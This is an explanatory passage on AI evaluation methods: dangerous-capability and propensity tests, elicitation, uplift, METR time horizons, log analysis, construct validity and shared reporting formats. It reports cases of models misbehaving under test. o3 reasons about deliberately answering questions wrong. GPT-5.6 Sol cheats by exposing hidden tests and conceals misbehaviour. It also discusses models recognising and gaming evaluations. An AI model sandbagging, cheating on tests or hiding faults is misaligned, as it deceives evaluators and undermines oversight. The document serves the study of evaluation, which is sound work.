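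By "extreme", Shevlane and colleagues mean, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They list nine abilities that could contribute to such harm:

- cyberattack
- deception
- persuasion
- political strategy
- acquiring weapons
- long-term planning
- building AI systems
- situational awareness
- self-proliferation

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes a rule of thumb: treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or it pursued harmful goals of its own. A model that can design a pathogen but always refuses would therefore still count as highly dangerous, because someone could steal it or find a jailbreak.

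Toxicologists distinguish hazard from risk. Bleach is hazardous wherever it is kept, but the risk depends on whether a child can reach the bottle. A dangerous-capability evaluation is roughly a hazard assessment for a model. The new term is useful because it directs attention to abilities that ordinary benchmarks seldom covered. Its weakness is the word "dangerous", since danger also depends on what people could already do without the model and how well others can defend themselves. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge that testing a model can't reveal these outside factors.

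"Propensity evaluation" has become a common name for a test of what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. The term is more neutral than "alignment evaluation", because a tester can measure how often a model flatters its users without deciding what a properly aligned model would do. Psychologists have long made nearly the same distinction between tests of maximum performance, such as an arithmetic exam, and tests of typical performance, such as a personality questionnaire. Their terms would have worked for AI testing too, and using them would have pointed testers to decades of advice about how people misrepresent themselves on questionnaires.

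Propensity is harder to test than capability, as Shevlane and colleagues expected. A model has to succeed only once to show that it can do something, but a tester who wants to rule out a harmful tendency needs to know how the model would behave in situations nobody has tried. A model's statement that it has no objection to being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent it.

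### Elicitation

A model can have an ability that its developer hasn't noticed. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some problems when prompted to reason step by step. Shevlane and colleagues concluded that evaluators must draw out hidden abilities by improving the prompt or training the model further. Frontier-evals groups call this capability elicitation, while NIST calls it performance optimisation.

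*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, treats elicitation as an experiment. Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union wrote the guide, which recommends dividing the tasks into sets. With 100 tasks, an evaluator might read the model's answers to four, use 72 to compare prompts and settings, and save 24 for the final score. The evaluator must not look at those 24 while making adjustments.

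Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts, and the model solves half the tasks on average with each one. If the results on the 24 final tasks vary independently between prompts, the best prompt will score nearly 70% by luck alone. An evaluator who picks the best prompt on those same tasks and reports its score will overstate the model's ability, while one who tries only a single bad prompt will understate it.

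Elicitation conflicts with benchmark builders' habit of keeping test conditions constant. A frontier-evals tester may give each model a different prompt and different tools, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. Each approach suits its own purpose, but if one laboratory tests a model with the tools that suit it best and another uses a standard set-up, their scores can't be compared to find out which model is better.

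Intelligence officers already used "elicitation" to mean drawing information out of people who don't realise they are giving it away, and statisticians used it to mean obtaining numerical judgements from experts. The word is still useful in AI testing because "prompt engineering" covers only part of the work and "optimisation" could mean improving the product itself.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much better people can do something with a model than without it. A model that gives correct instructions for growing a bacterium may not make an attack more likely, because the same instructions may be in a textbook. To measure uplift, researchers compare the results of people assigned to use the model with those of people assigned to use only another resource, such as an internet search.

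For example, if 12 of 40 people complete a laboratory plan with a model and 8 of 40 do so with a search engine, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Reporting only the 30% success rate with the model would have made it look much more dangerous.

Medical researchers would call uplift a treatment effect, and marketing analysts already used the word when estimating how many extra customers an advertisement had brought in. The AI usage adds no new mathematics, but unlike "dangerous capability", it reminds readers to ask what the result is being compared with. The word also applies to beneficial effects, such as how much faster a model makes a team of programmers.

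### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

In poker and golf, a sandbagger hides his strength to gain an advantage later. AI evaluators say a model is sandbagging if it strategically underperforms on a test. Shevlane and colleagues had already raised the underlying worry in 2023, writing that evaluators would need to rule out a model deliberately appearing safe in order to pass.

There is now some evidence of such reasoning. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that doing too well on physics questions would bring a penalty, so it should answer some incorrectly. In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, and someone who saw only its answers would have had no reason to suspect this.

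Clinical psychologists call this problem malingering. One of their checks uses multiple-choice questions. A person who guesses on 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right, so a score of five suggests that the person knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. A model could defeat this check by aiming for 25 or any other believable score. The term "sandbagging" describes the same old idea without suggesting illness. It does imply a purpose, so evaluators should not apply it to every unexpectedly low score, because the model may have lacked a tool it needed.

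Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Shevlane and colleagues included it under "situational awareness", which also covers a model's knowledge of what it is and which company trained it. Evaluation awareness alone is easier to test. A carelessly designed test can also contain clues that it is a test. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, mention AgentHarm, a test of whether models carry out harmful requests. Researchers noticed only later that its error messages displayed a file path containing the word "benchmark".

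Psychologists have several terms for changes in behaviour under observation, including the Hawthorne effect, named after a factory where researchers thought workers had become more productive because they were being studied. "Evaluation awareness" is a useful addition because it describes only a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not its behaviour changes. A model may also have read about the test it is taking.

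Testers can check a model's output for signs of test awareness. The International Network recommends reporting any remark that shows it, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The absence of such remarks is therefore weak evidence that a model is unaware. METR faced the same difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, which openly cheated and sometimes concealed misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught this, since worse tendencies would probably have been noticed too. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to hide them.

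### The 50% time horizon

METR's best-known contribution to this vocabulary is the 50% time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper's title originally referred to "Long Tasks", and the present title, which adds "Software", describes the evidence better.

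METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person, so it hires and times professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in the current set lack a usable human time, and that METR relies on an expert's estimate for these.

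METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff test a model. They connect the model to a harness, the software that supplies its prompts and tools and manages its context. They adjust the harness on a small set of tasks, then have the model attempt each task in a larger set six times. Software and staff search the records of these attempts for signs of cheating, and several people review the suspicious cases. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

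METR then fits a curve relating success to task length. For a model with horizon h, the predicted chance of completing a task of length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

The slope b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses base-2 logarithms, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by b. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

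Suppose a hypothetical model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon that is ln 4 / 0.6, or about 2.3, doublings shorter than an hour, which is about 12 minutes. A second model with the same 60-minute horizon but a slope of 1.2 would have about an 8% chance of success on the four-hour task and an 80% horizon of about 27 minutes.

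| Human time for the task | Success with slope 0.6 | Success with slope 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 77% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 23% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 8% |

The second model's 80% horizon is about 27 minutes. A company that needs reliable help with short tasks would prefer that model, although both would appear at the same height on METR's graph.

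The logistic curve is also a modeling choice. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers an alternative in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a task would take a human. If such an agent had a 50% horizon of one hour, its success rate would halve with each additional hour of task length. It would complete 6% of four-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be about 19 minutes.

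Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested whether a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with each doubling of the time a human needs to do it. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve shared by all models, and judged the fit on data they had held back. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between two and 30 minutes. The horizon is therefore a less reliable measure of progress, because going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

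### How people misread the horizon

The graph spread far beyond the people who made it. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), the host told Rein, a METR researcher, that the original paper was probably the best-known work he had been involved in "in the AI existential risk community". Nguyen and Fithian note that the *New York Times* compared the graph to Moore's law, the long-standing trend in computer chips, and that it helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

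A time horizon given in hours is easy to misunderstand. Aigazine, a website about AI, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of roughly 6.5 hours and could complete half the assignments "within that window", as if METR had timed the model. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method correctly but also loosely refers to the longest task a model can complete, whereas the invented model above has a one-hour horizon and still completes some four-hour tasks. Some news reports explain the measure correctly, including eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), which states that the horizon does not measure continuous running time.

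METR's website corrects the main misunderstandings about time horizons. The hours measure how hard a task is for a person, and a model that succeeds is usually several times faster. That person is more like a newly hired contractor than an employee who knows the project, because METR's workers start with little background. An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that AI can replace everyone who works an eight-hour day. The tasks are mostly about software and have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals.

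A model that succeeds "half the time" on tasks of a given length could always solve half of them, or it could have an even chance on each. METR found that GPT-5 fell between the two on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. It always solved about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026 one of the original paper's main authors published a list of limitations through METR (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required a model to use a computer by looking at the screen. He added that a 50% horizon does not mean people can delegate all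 shorter tasks to the model, because some are worth automating only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time.

He still defended the long-run trend, with good reason. Task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so a moderate error in one model's horizon has little effect on the slope. Estimates of recent changes are less reliable. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that the original set had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving. The METR list's author agreed that the shortage of long tasks was becoming a problem. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and that results were growing more sensitive to modelling choices as models solved more of the tasks.

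### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR's runs of GPT-5.6 Sol yielded three very different time horizons. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

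A simplified example shows how much the scoring rule matters. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take people 16 hours. It submits 75 correct answers but cheats on 50 of them. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 25%. If the tester discards the 50 attempts where the model cheated, 25 of the remaining 50 succeed, a rate of 50%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 75%. Putting each rate into the formula with a slope of 0.6 gives the hypothetical horizons below.

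| Treatment of cheating | Invented model | GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate | METR's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 4.5 hours | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 16 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | 57 hours | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not regard any of the three results as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval was so wide. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, though a cybersecurity evaluator would want to know if a model can find a way into hidden tests.

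Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* converted the largest figure into nearly seven working weeks. The arithmetic is right, but METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours. METR judged that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and did not believe Sol could fully automate AI research. The horizon was supposed to inform such judgements, but METR had to rely mainly on other evidence.

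The last model METR had added to its public list was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026. METR added the warning about 16 hours at the same time. Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October, say the graph ended there.

### Reading the logs

People inside these groups have criticised their methods for some time. In January 2024 Apollo Research called for a "science of evals", because evaluators were asking others to base important decisions on methods that were still immature. Two joint papers from 2026 address part of this, arguing that testers should examine the log of what a model did, including its reasoning, tool use and error messages, as well as whether it passed.

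Dubois and colleagues are from the British institute, its American counterpart CAISI, METR, the research organisation RAND and several other places. They observe that much of what people know about log analysis is in blog posts and internal reports, and want a common method and language. Two of them, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo of Cambridge, also helped write the survey by Burden and colleagues that divided AI evaluation into six paradigms.

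Their running example is a test with 40 hacking challenges, on which a model had done unexpectedly badly. They read some of the logs and found that it had sometimes refused to continue because a step seemed too dangerous. Searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" caught a few of these refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many different ways. They then used a "scanner", in this case a second language model that reads each log and looks for a defined behaviour, and people checked a sample of its decisions. Inspect Scout, a companion to Inspect, provides the software. A tester who had looked only at the score might have concluded that the model couldn't hack, when the score was partly due to refusals. In the groups' terms, the model's propensity to refuse had lowered its measured capability.

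Kirgis's co-authors include Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, and staff of the British institute. The group re-examined τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. The benchmark often uses a strict measure under which an agent gets credit for a task only if it succeeds on all of several attempts, here five. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would pass all five only about a third of the time.

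Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the supposedly correct answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. The researchers conclude that the benchmark had understated the models' ability by about half.

The corrected score could still be too high, even though the faults are real and people checked each one. A score of 20.8% on 50 tasks is equivalent to 10.4 full successes, and 40.0% on 25 tasks is equivalent to ten. The models had therefore scored almost nothing on the faulty tasks, so removing those was bound to nearly double the average. Kirgis and colleagues also began by looking at tasks that almost every model failed, which is a better way to find errors that lower scores than errors that raise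 them.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but the logs also showed that simulated customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's rules, for example by granting an undeserved refund.

Kirgis and colleagues answer several objections to log analysis. Some argue that better benchmarks would make it unnecessary. They reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut a capable model will find, and Sol's behaviour supports them. Another objection is that a language model reading the logs can make mistakes, which someone would then have to check. They accept this, but argue that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is easier than carrying out the original task. That is plausible for an obvious refusal but less so for subtle deception. Dubois and colleagues likewise note that scanners detect explicit signs of cheating better than subtle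 ones.

Access to logs may be the hardest obstacle. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release logs along with their scores, if necessary only to approved evaluators and with sensitive parts removed. Developers can object that logs expose trade secrets or users' private data, and that published answers would end up in the training data of later models. METR's staff could read Sol's raw reasoning under an agreement with OpenAI, but an academic who doubts METR's count of cheating attempts has no such agreement and can't repeat the count.

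## Construct validity: the measurement researchers' criticism and shared formats for reporting results

Logs can show that a model cheated or refused to continue, but they are less useful for deciding whether a legitimate score measures what the test's name suggests. Suppose a model answers 95% of a set of school maths questions correctly, and its developer announces that it can reason. The announcement could be misleading even if every answer is genuine, because the questions may mostly test reading and arithmetic.

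Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, an idea that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in 1955. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence. Researchers infer it from things they can observe, such as answers to a questionnaire. A test has construct validity if its results support the researchers' claims about the quality.

### From a concept to a score

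*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) compares AI testing with attempts to measure democracy or media bias, which social scientists have been measuring for more than fifty years even though people disagree about what the words mean. The group, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, adapted a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. A tester turns a broad idea (the "background concept") into an explicit definition (the "systematised concept"), builds measuring instruments from the definition, applies them to a sample, and checks whether the results mean what they appear to mean.

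Their main example is text that demeans social groups, which is part of what testers often call toxicity. Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to know how often its chatbot produces such text.

The chain has to choose which groups to consider, perhaps women, people over 40 and disabled people, and decide what counts as demeaning. Wallach and colleagues quote a definition that includes text threatening people's "sense of security or dignity", but nobody can count such threats without knowing what they look like. Research on language offers some specific patterns, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. The chain can count each pattern in a reply and add up the counts. This step fails if the list of patterns omits something important. Disabled customers might point out, for example, that it doesn't cover calling them "inspirational". Adding up the counts is also a choice, because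 it gives a comparison with vermin the same weight as one with furniture.

People or software then have to count the patterns. Sociolinguists are good at recognising them, members of the groups may notice things that others miss, and crowdworkers cost less but may need more training. Even a good definition can lead to bad measurements if the annotators' instructions are vague or a bug leaves one pattern out of the total.

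When the chain applies the instrument, the result depends on which replies it samples. Suppose one customer in ten mentions being old, and 5% of the replies to those customers are demeaning, while no other replies are. A random sample of 1,000 replies will contain about five demeaning ones, or 0.5%. In a sample of replies only to customers who mention being old, the rate will be about 5%. Both figures are correct, but someone who sees only the 0.5% could conclude that older customers rarely receive demeaning replies.

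In the last step of the chain, researchers have to check their results. No set of correct answers exists for demeaning text, so Wallach and colleagues recommend collecting several kinds of evidence.

| Kind of validity | Question | Sign of trouble in the pharmacy's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the measure look reasonable? | A colleague notices that the list contains no slurs. |
| Content | Does it cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Disabled customers name a pattern that the list omits. |
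| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same concept? | A classifier trained on the same patterns gives very different counts. |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other concepts? | The score rises with any hostile reply, even one that mentions no group. |
| Hypothesis | Does it confirm what people already know about the concept? | Demeaning text is a common cause of complaints, but the score has no relation to complaints. |
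| Predictive | Does it predict related things outside the test? | The score doesn't help to predict which customers' messages mentioned one of the groups. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the results? | A filter based on the score blocks advice to a disabled customer who is writing about her own life. |

According to Wallach and colleagues, machine-learning researchers often build an instrument to measure a concept without first defining the concept precisely. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotypes, gave only general definitions. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to use their own judgement about, for example, whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype. If they disagreed, nobody can say exactly what the final score measures. A separate written definition also lets more people join the debate, since a customer can object to a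 list of phrases far more easily than to a scoring program.

Convergent and discriminant validity have a mathematical form as well. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) expresses them with a latent factor model. The simplest version treats a model's score on a benchmark as the sum of an underlying ability and everything else:

x = λθ + ε

Here x is the score and θ is the ability, both scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The loading λ is how strongly the score depends on the ability, and ε covers chance and anything peculiar to that benchmark. If the ε terms of two benchmarks are unrelated to each other and to the ability, the correlation between their scores is the product of their loadings. Two maths benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should therefore correlate at 0.72 across many models.

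Such a correlation would be evidence of convergence, but it wouldn't show that the shared ability is mathematical. If a history quiz also correlated at about 0.7 with both benchmarks, the common factor might be something much broader, such as model size.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often benchmark builders do this work. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing and used a keyword search to narrow these to 2,189. A language model then discarded papers that were clearly off topic, which left 522. Twenty-nine experts read those, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered 21 questions about each.

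| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| The paper offers evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Some items come from earlier benchmarks | 42.6% |
| The builders chose some or all items because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
| The paper uses statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results | 16.0% |
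| The tasks are complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost every paper had a weakness. The lack of statistics is perhaps the least excusable, because it is so easy to fix. If two chatbots score 82% and 79% on separate sets of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is about four percentage points, so the three-point lead could easily be due to chance.

Convenient test items can mislead in less obvious ways. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses those questions doesn't test how well a model handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models.

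Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Even careful benchmark builders can face this problem, because people disagree about what counts as harm. Bean and colleagues advise builders who measure such concepts to state which definition they are using and what it leaves out.

Bean and colleagues also apply their advice to GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. Its makers described the problems clearly, wrote them from scratch and reported how much results varied between runs. But the problems require reading and arithmetic as well as logic. The makers gave their own model a calculator to help with the arithmetic, whereas Bean and colleagues would have built a solution into the benchmark itself, so that scores didn't depend on each tester's set-up. When other researchers wrote similar new questions, models did significantly worse, probably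 because the originals were in their training data. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but doubt its validity as evidence of logical reasoning.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. Two experts independently reviewed a random sample of 46 papers and agreed moderately, with a score of 0.52 after correcting for chance. The review also covers only conference papers, so it leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, which is how most work by frontier-evals groups appears. Bean and colleagues do include frontier-evals work by Phuong and colleagues among their good examples. They praise it for defining an abstract ability clearly and for running repeated trials, which showed that models could solve some tasks but rarely did. Mary Phuong had also helped write the 2023 paper that defined dangerous-capability evaluations.

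### Lessons from medicine, cars and aircraft

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) considers how other industries learned to test their products. Wallach and researchers from Google DeepMind and Anthropic co-wrote the paper, so some of the criticism comes from inside the companies that build the models.

Drug companies test drugs in stages to protect patients, but doctors, patients and manufacturers also report side effects after a drug goes on sale. Such reports helped reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination, and led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. Weidinger and colleagues want AI developers to learn from use in the same way. If monitoring showed that a model wrote working code that users often misunderstood, developers could start testing whether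 its code was easy to read.

What people measure can also change, as it did in car safety. The industry first focused on drivers' mistakes, then on protecting occupants in a crash, and European regulators later added pedestrian and cyclist safety. In the United States, a government agency could enforce standards and have defective vehicles recalled. AI testing has few institutions with comparable money or power. Running HELM, Stanford's large collection of benchmarks, once on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models and took 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the rest.

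The comparison with medicine has limits, because a drug treats a particular condition, while schoolchildren, lawyers and hospitals may all use the same language model. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to decide what to measure, and suggest starting with high-risk uses. They also report that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI had taken account of how people interact with the system, as a trial with patients using the pharmacy's chatbot would.

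### What testers can say in reply

Testers can object that validation takes longer than a model's useful life. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three months after METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wallach and colleagues themselves say that a tester must check validity again whenever the context changes, and a new model changes the context. The new model may recognise the test or find a shortcut that its predecessor missed. A frontier-evals group that completed every check in the table above before publishing might never report on a model that people were still using.

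A rough warning can also be useful. A smoke alarm that sometimes reacts to toast is still worth having, because missing a fire is so dangerous. METR considered none of its three time horizons for Sol a robust measurement, but readers learned something important from the cheating that had made those figures unreliable.

This defence works better for alarming results than for reassuring ones. One successful break-in shows that a model can hack, but a failed attempt means little unless the test covers hacking well enough, which is a question about validity. Developers rely on reassuring results when they decide to release a model.

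Wallach and colleagues have heard the objection in conversation that current tests are flawed but "kind of work". They answer that this is no longer enough when so many people use the systems, and that high-stakes decisions need stronger evidence. They argue that testers who already think about their assumptions should find it fairly easy to write them down, but concede that changing a whole field's habits will take a lot of work. Their case would be stronger with an example of a real release decision that more careful measurement would have changed. *Position* explains how a test can go wrong but doesn't estimate how often this leads to a bad decision.

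The history of thermometers, which Weidinger and colleagues mention, supports both sides. Early thermometers gave conflicting readings, and from these conflicts scientists learned which liquids were reliable and eventually what temperature was. They used poor instruments for a long time, but they could improve them only because they compared the readings. AI testers can do the same if they report how they obtained each score.

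### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive, game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which doesn't favour any one developer, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing context, the information available to the model at each step. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3".

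The foundation uses 62.7% to compare models, but a company that plans to run Astra with OpenAI's software may reasonably care more about the 99.9%. The gap also raises a question of construct validity, which is whether ARC-AGI-3 should measure a model's ability to keep track of a long game. If it should, OpenAI's software did some of the model's work. If not, the standard harness understated the model's ability. Readers can consider this question only if the harness is named alongside the score.

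*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes an older case in which testers reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, because they used different harnesses. No standard correction can remove such effects, because they vary between models. On one test examined in the paper, switching agent harnesses substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another.

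Even results reported under the same metric name may have been calculated differently. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Testers add up the model's prediction errors, divide by the length of the text and take the exponential. Some count the length in words, while others count it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. For the same model and text, Batzner and colleagues got 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. A researcher who saw these two figures in separate papers could conclude that the second model was much worse, even if it was the same model.

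### Every Eval Ever

Batzner and colleagues belong to the EvalEval Coalition, a network of researchers from universities, companies and non-profits that has built two tools for reporting results. Every Eval Ever is a standard format and a public database on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Each record describes one run of an evaluation in a form that software can read. It has up to five parts:

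- who produced the result, and whether they also made the model
- which model they tested, and how they gained access to it
- the settings, such as the temperature (how much randomness the model uses)
- the scores, with the range of each metric and whether a higher number is better
- optionally, the individual questions and answers, including an agent's use of tools

Contributors can fill in a record themselves or use a converter, which translates the output of existing software. The coalition wrote converters for HELM, a popular open-source harness, and Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework. Software then checks that the record follows the format. If two results conflict, the database keeps both, so a reader can find LLaMA's 63.7 and 48.8 side by side, with whatever is known about their origins.

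By 4 May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from over a hundred contributions. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The collection leans towards commercial products, and five companies made 23 of the 24 systems that appear most often.

The format requires very little information, so that people can add old results even if nobody recorded the settings. This is why 98% of the entries don't identify the service that ran the model. A stricter format would have made the database more informative but excluded most published results, including many that researchers still cite.

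The records have already helped researchers find mistakes. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three models and compared each answer with the official results. On one reasoning test, a software fault had left the recorded answers of a model called Pythia blank, so its official scores were zero, which a reader would have taken for a lack of reasoning ability. In the new run, Pythia produced answers and a few were correct.

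### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* describes the coalition's other tool, which helps people interpret these records. The tool combines the records with information about models and with descriptions of benchmarks that a language model extracted from papers and websites. Readers can use it to trace a broad claim to its source. For example, the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" refers to its accuracy on the advanced questions in a smaller set called MATH-500.

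Each card shows whether the settings needed to repeat a test are available, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether reports from different sources agree. Researchers can see the names of the missing settings, while policymakers get a plain-language note, such as that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model. For Astra, a card could show that two scores differed and list the harness as a possible reason, if somebody had recorded the harness.

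By June 2026 the tool covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Three findings stand out:

- For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting was missing, usually the temperature or the maximum length of an answer.
- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
- In 94 of the 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold.

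Some of these differences may come from matching errors. In a check of 200 benchmark names, the project's software identified only 77.4% correctly, so it may sometimes compare results from different tests. *Evaluation Cards* cites scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on the same benchmark, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and the example doesn't include the size each organisation tested.

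Another headline figure, the median documentation score, reflects how many descriptions the project has extracted at least as much as what benchmark builders have published. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation the project wanted, or three of 28 items. But the project had extracted descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, and the rest were bound to score badly. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a description scored 93% and those without scored 11%.

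To decide what a card should contain, the coalition interviewed 12 people who run or use evaluations and reviewed 52 papers from 2020 to 2025 that recommended ways to conduct or report them. Two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations from the papers and labelled each with the stages of work it concerned. Of these, 320 (44%) concerned reporting and transparency, and only 15 (2%) concerned instrumentation. Instrumentation means the tools, logging and technical set-up for running a test, including the kind of software that changed Astra's score by 37 points.

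The contrast is smaller if designing a test (26% of recommendations) and choosing metrics (22%) count as part of running it. The reviewers also looked specifically for papers that proposed reporting standards, which would raise the share of recommendations about disclosure. Only 5% of recommendations concerned monitoring after release, the practice that Weidinger and colleagues admire in medicine.

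A complete card can still describe a bad test. *Evaluation Cards* warns that developers might present thorough documentation as proof of quality, which is partly why the tool gives no grades. A card for the pharmacy's measure of demeaning text could list every setting and every instruction given to annotators, but a reader would still need to ask a disabled customer whether the list of phrases made sense.

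### Whether testers use the formats

The case for adoption by frontier-evals groups rests mainly on shared software. A converter exists for Inspect, so the UK AI Security Institute and other users of that framework could submit results with little extra work. The coalition says it is in contact with the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. Three of the people it interviewed run or oversee evaluations at government agencies, and one of them called the cards better than the other ways of reviewing results. Institute staff also helped write *Measuring what Matters*, so at least some people there take the measurement researchers' criticism seriously.

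None of this shows that the institute, METR or Apollo Research publishes its own results in either format. Employees of Meta and IBM helped write *Every Eval Ever*, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or any of the leading frontier-evals groups did. The database contains scores that developers reported for their own models, but the developers didn't necessarily submit them, because the coalition collects many results from public leaderboards and papers. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both developers and outsiders, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. This suggests that the developers had not adopted the format, since they would presumably have filled in settings such as the temperature if they had.

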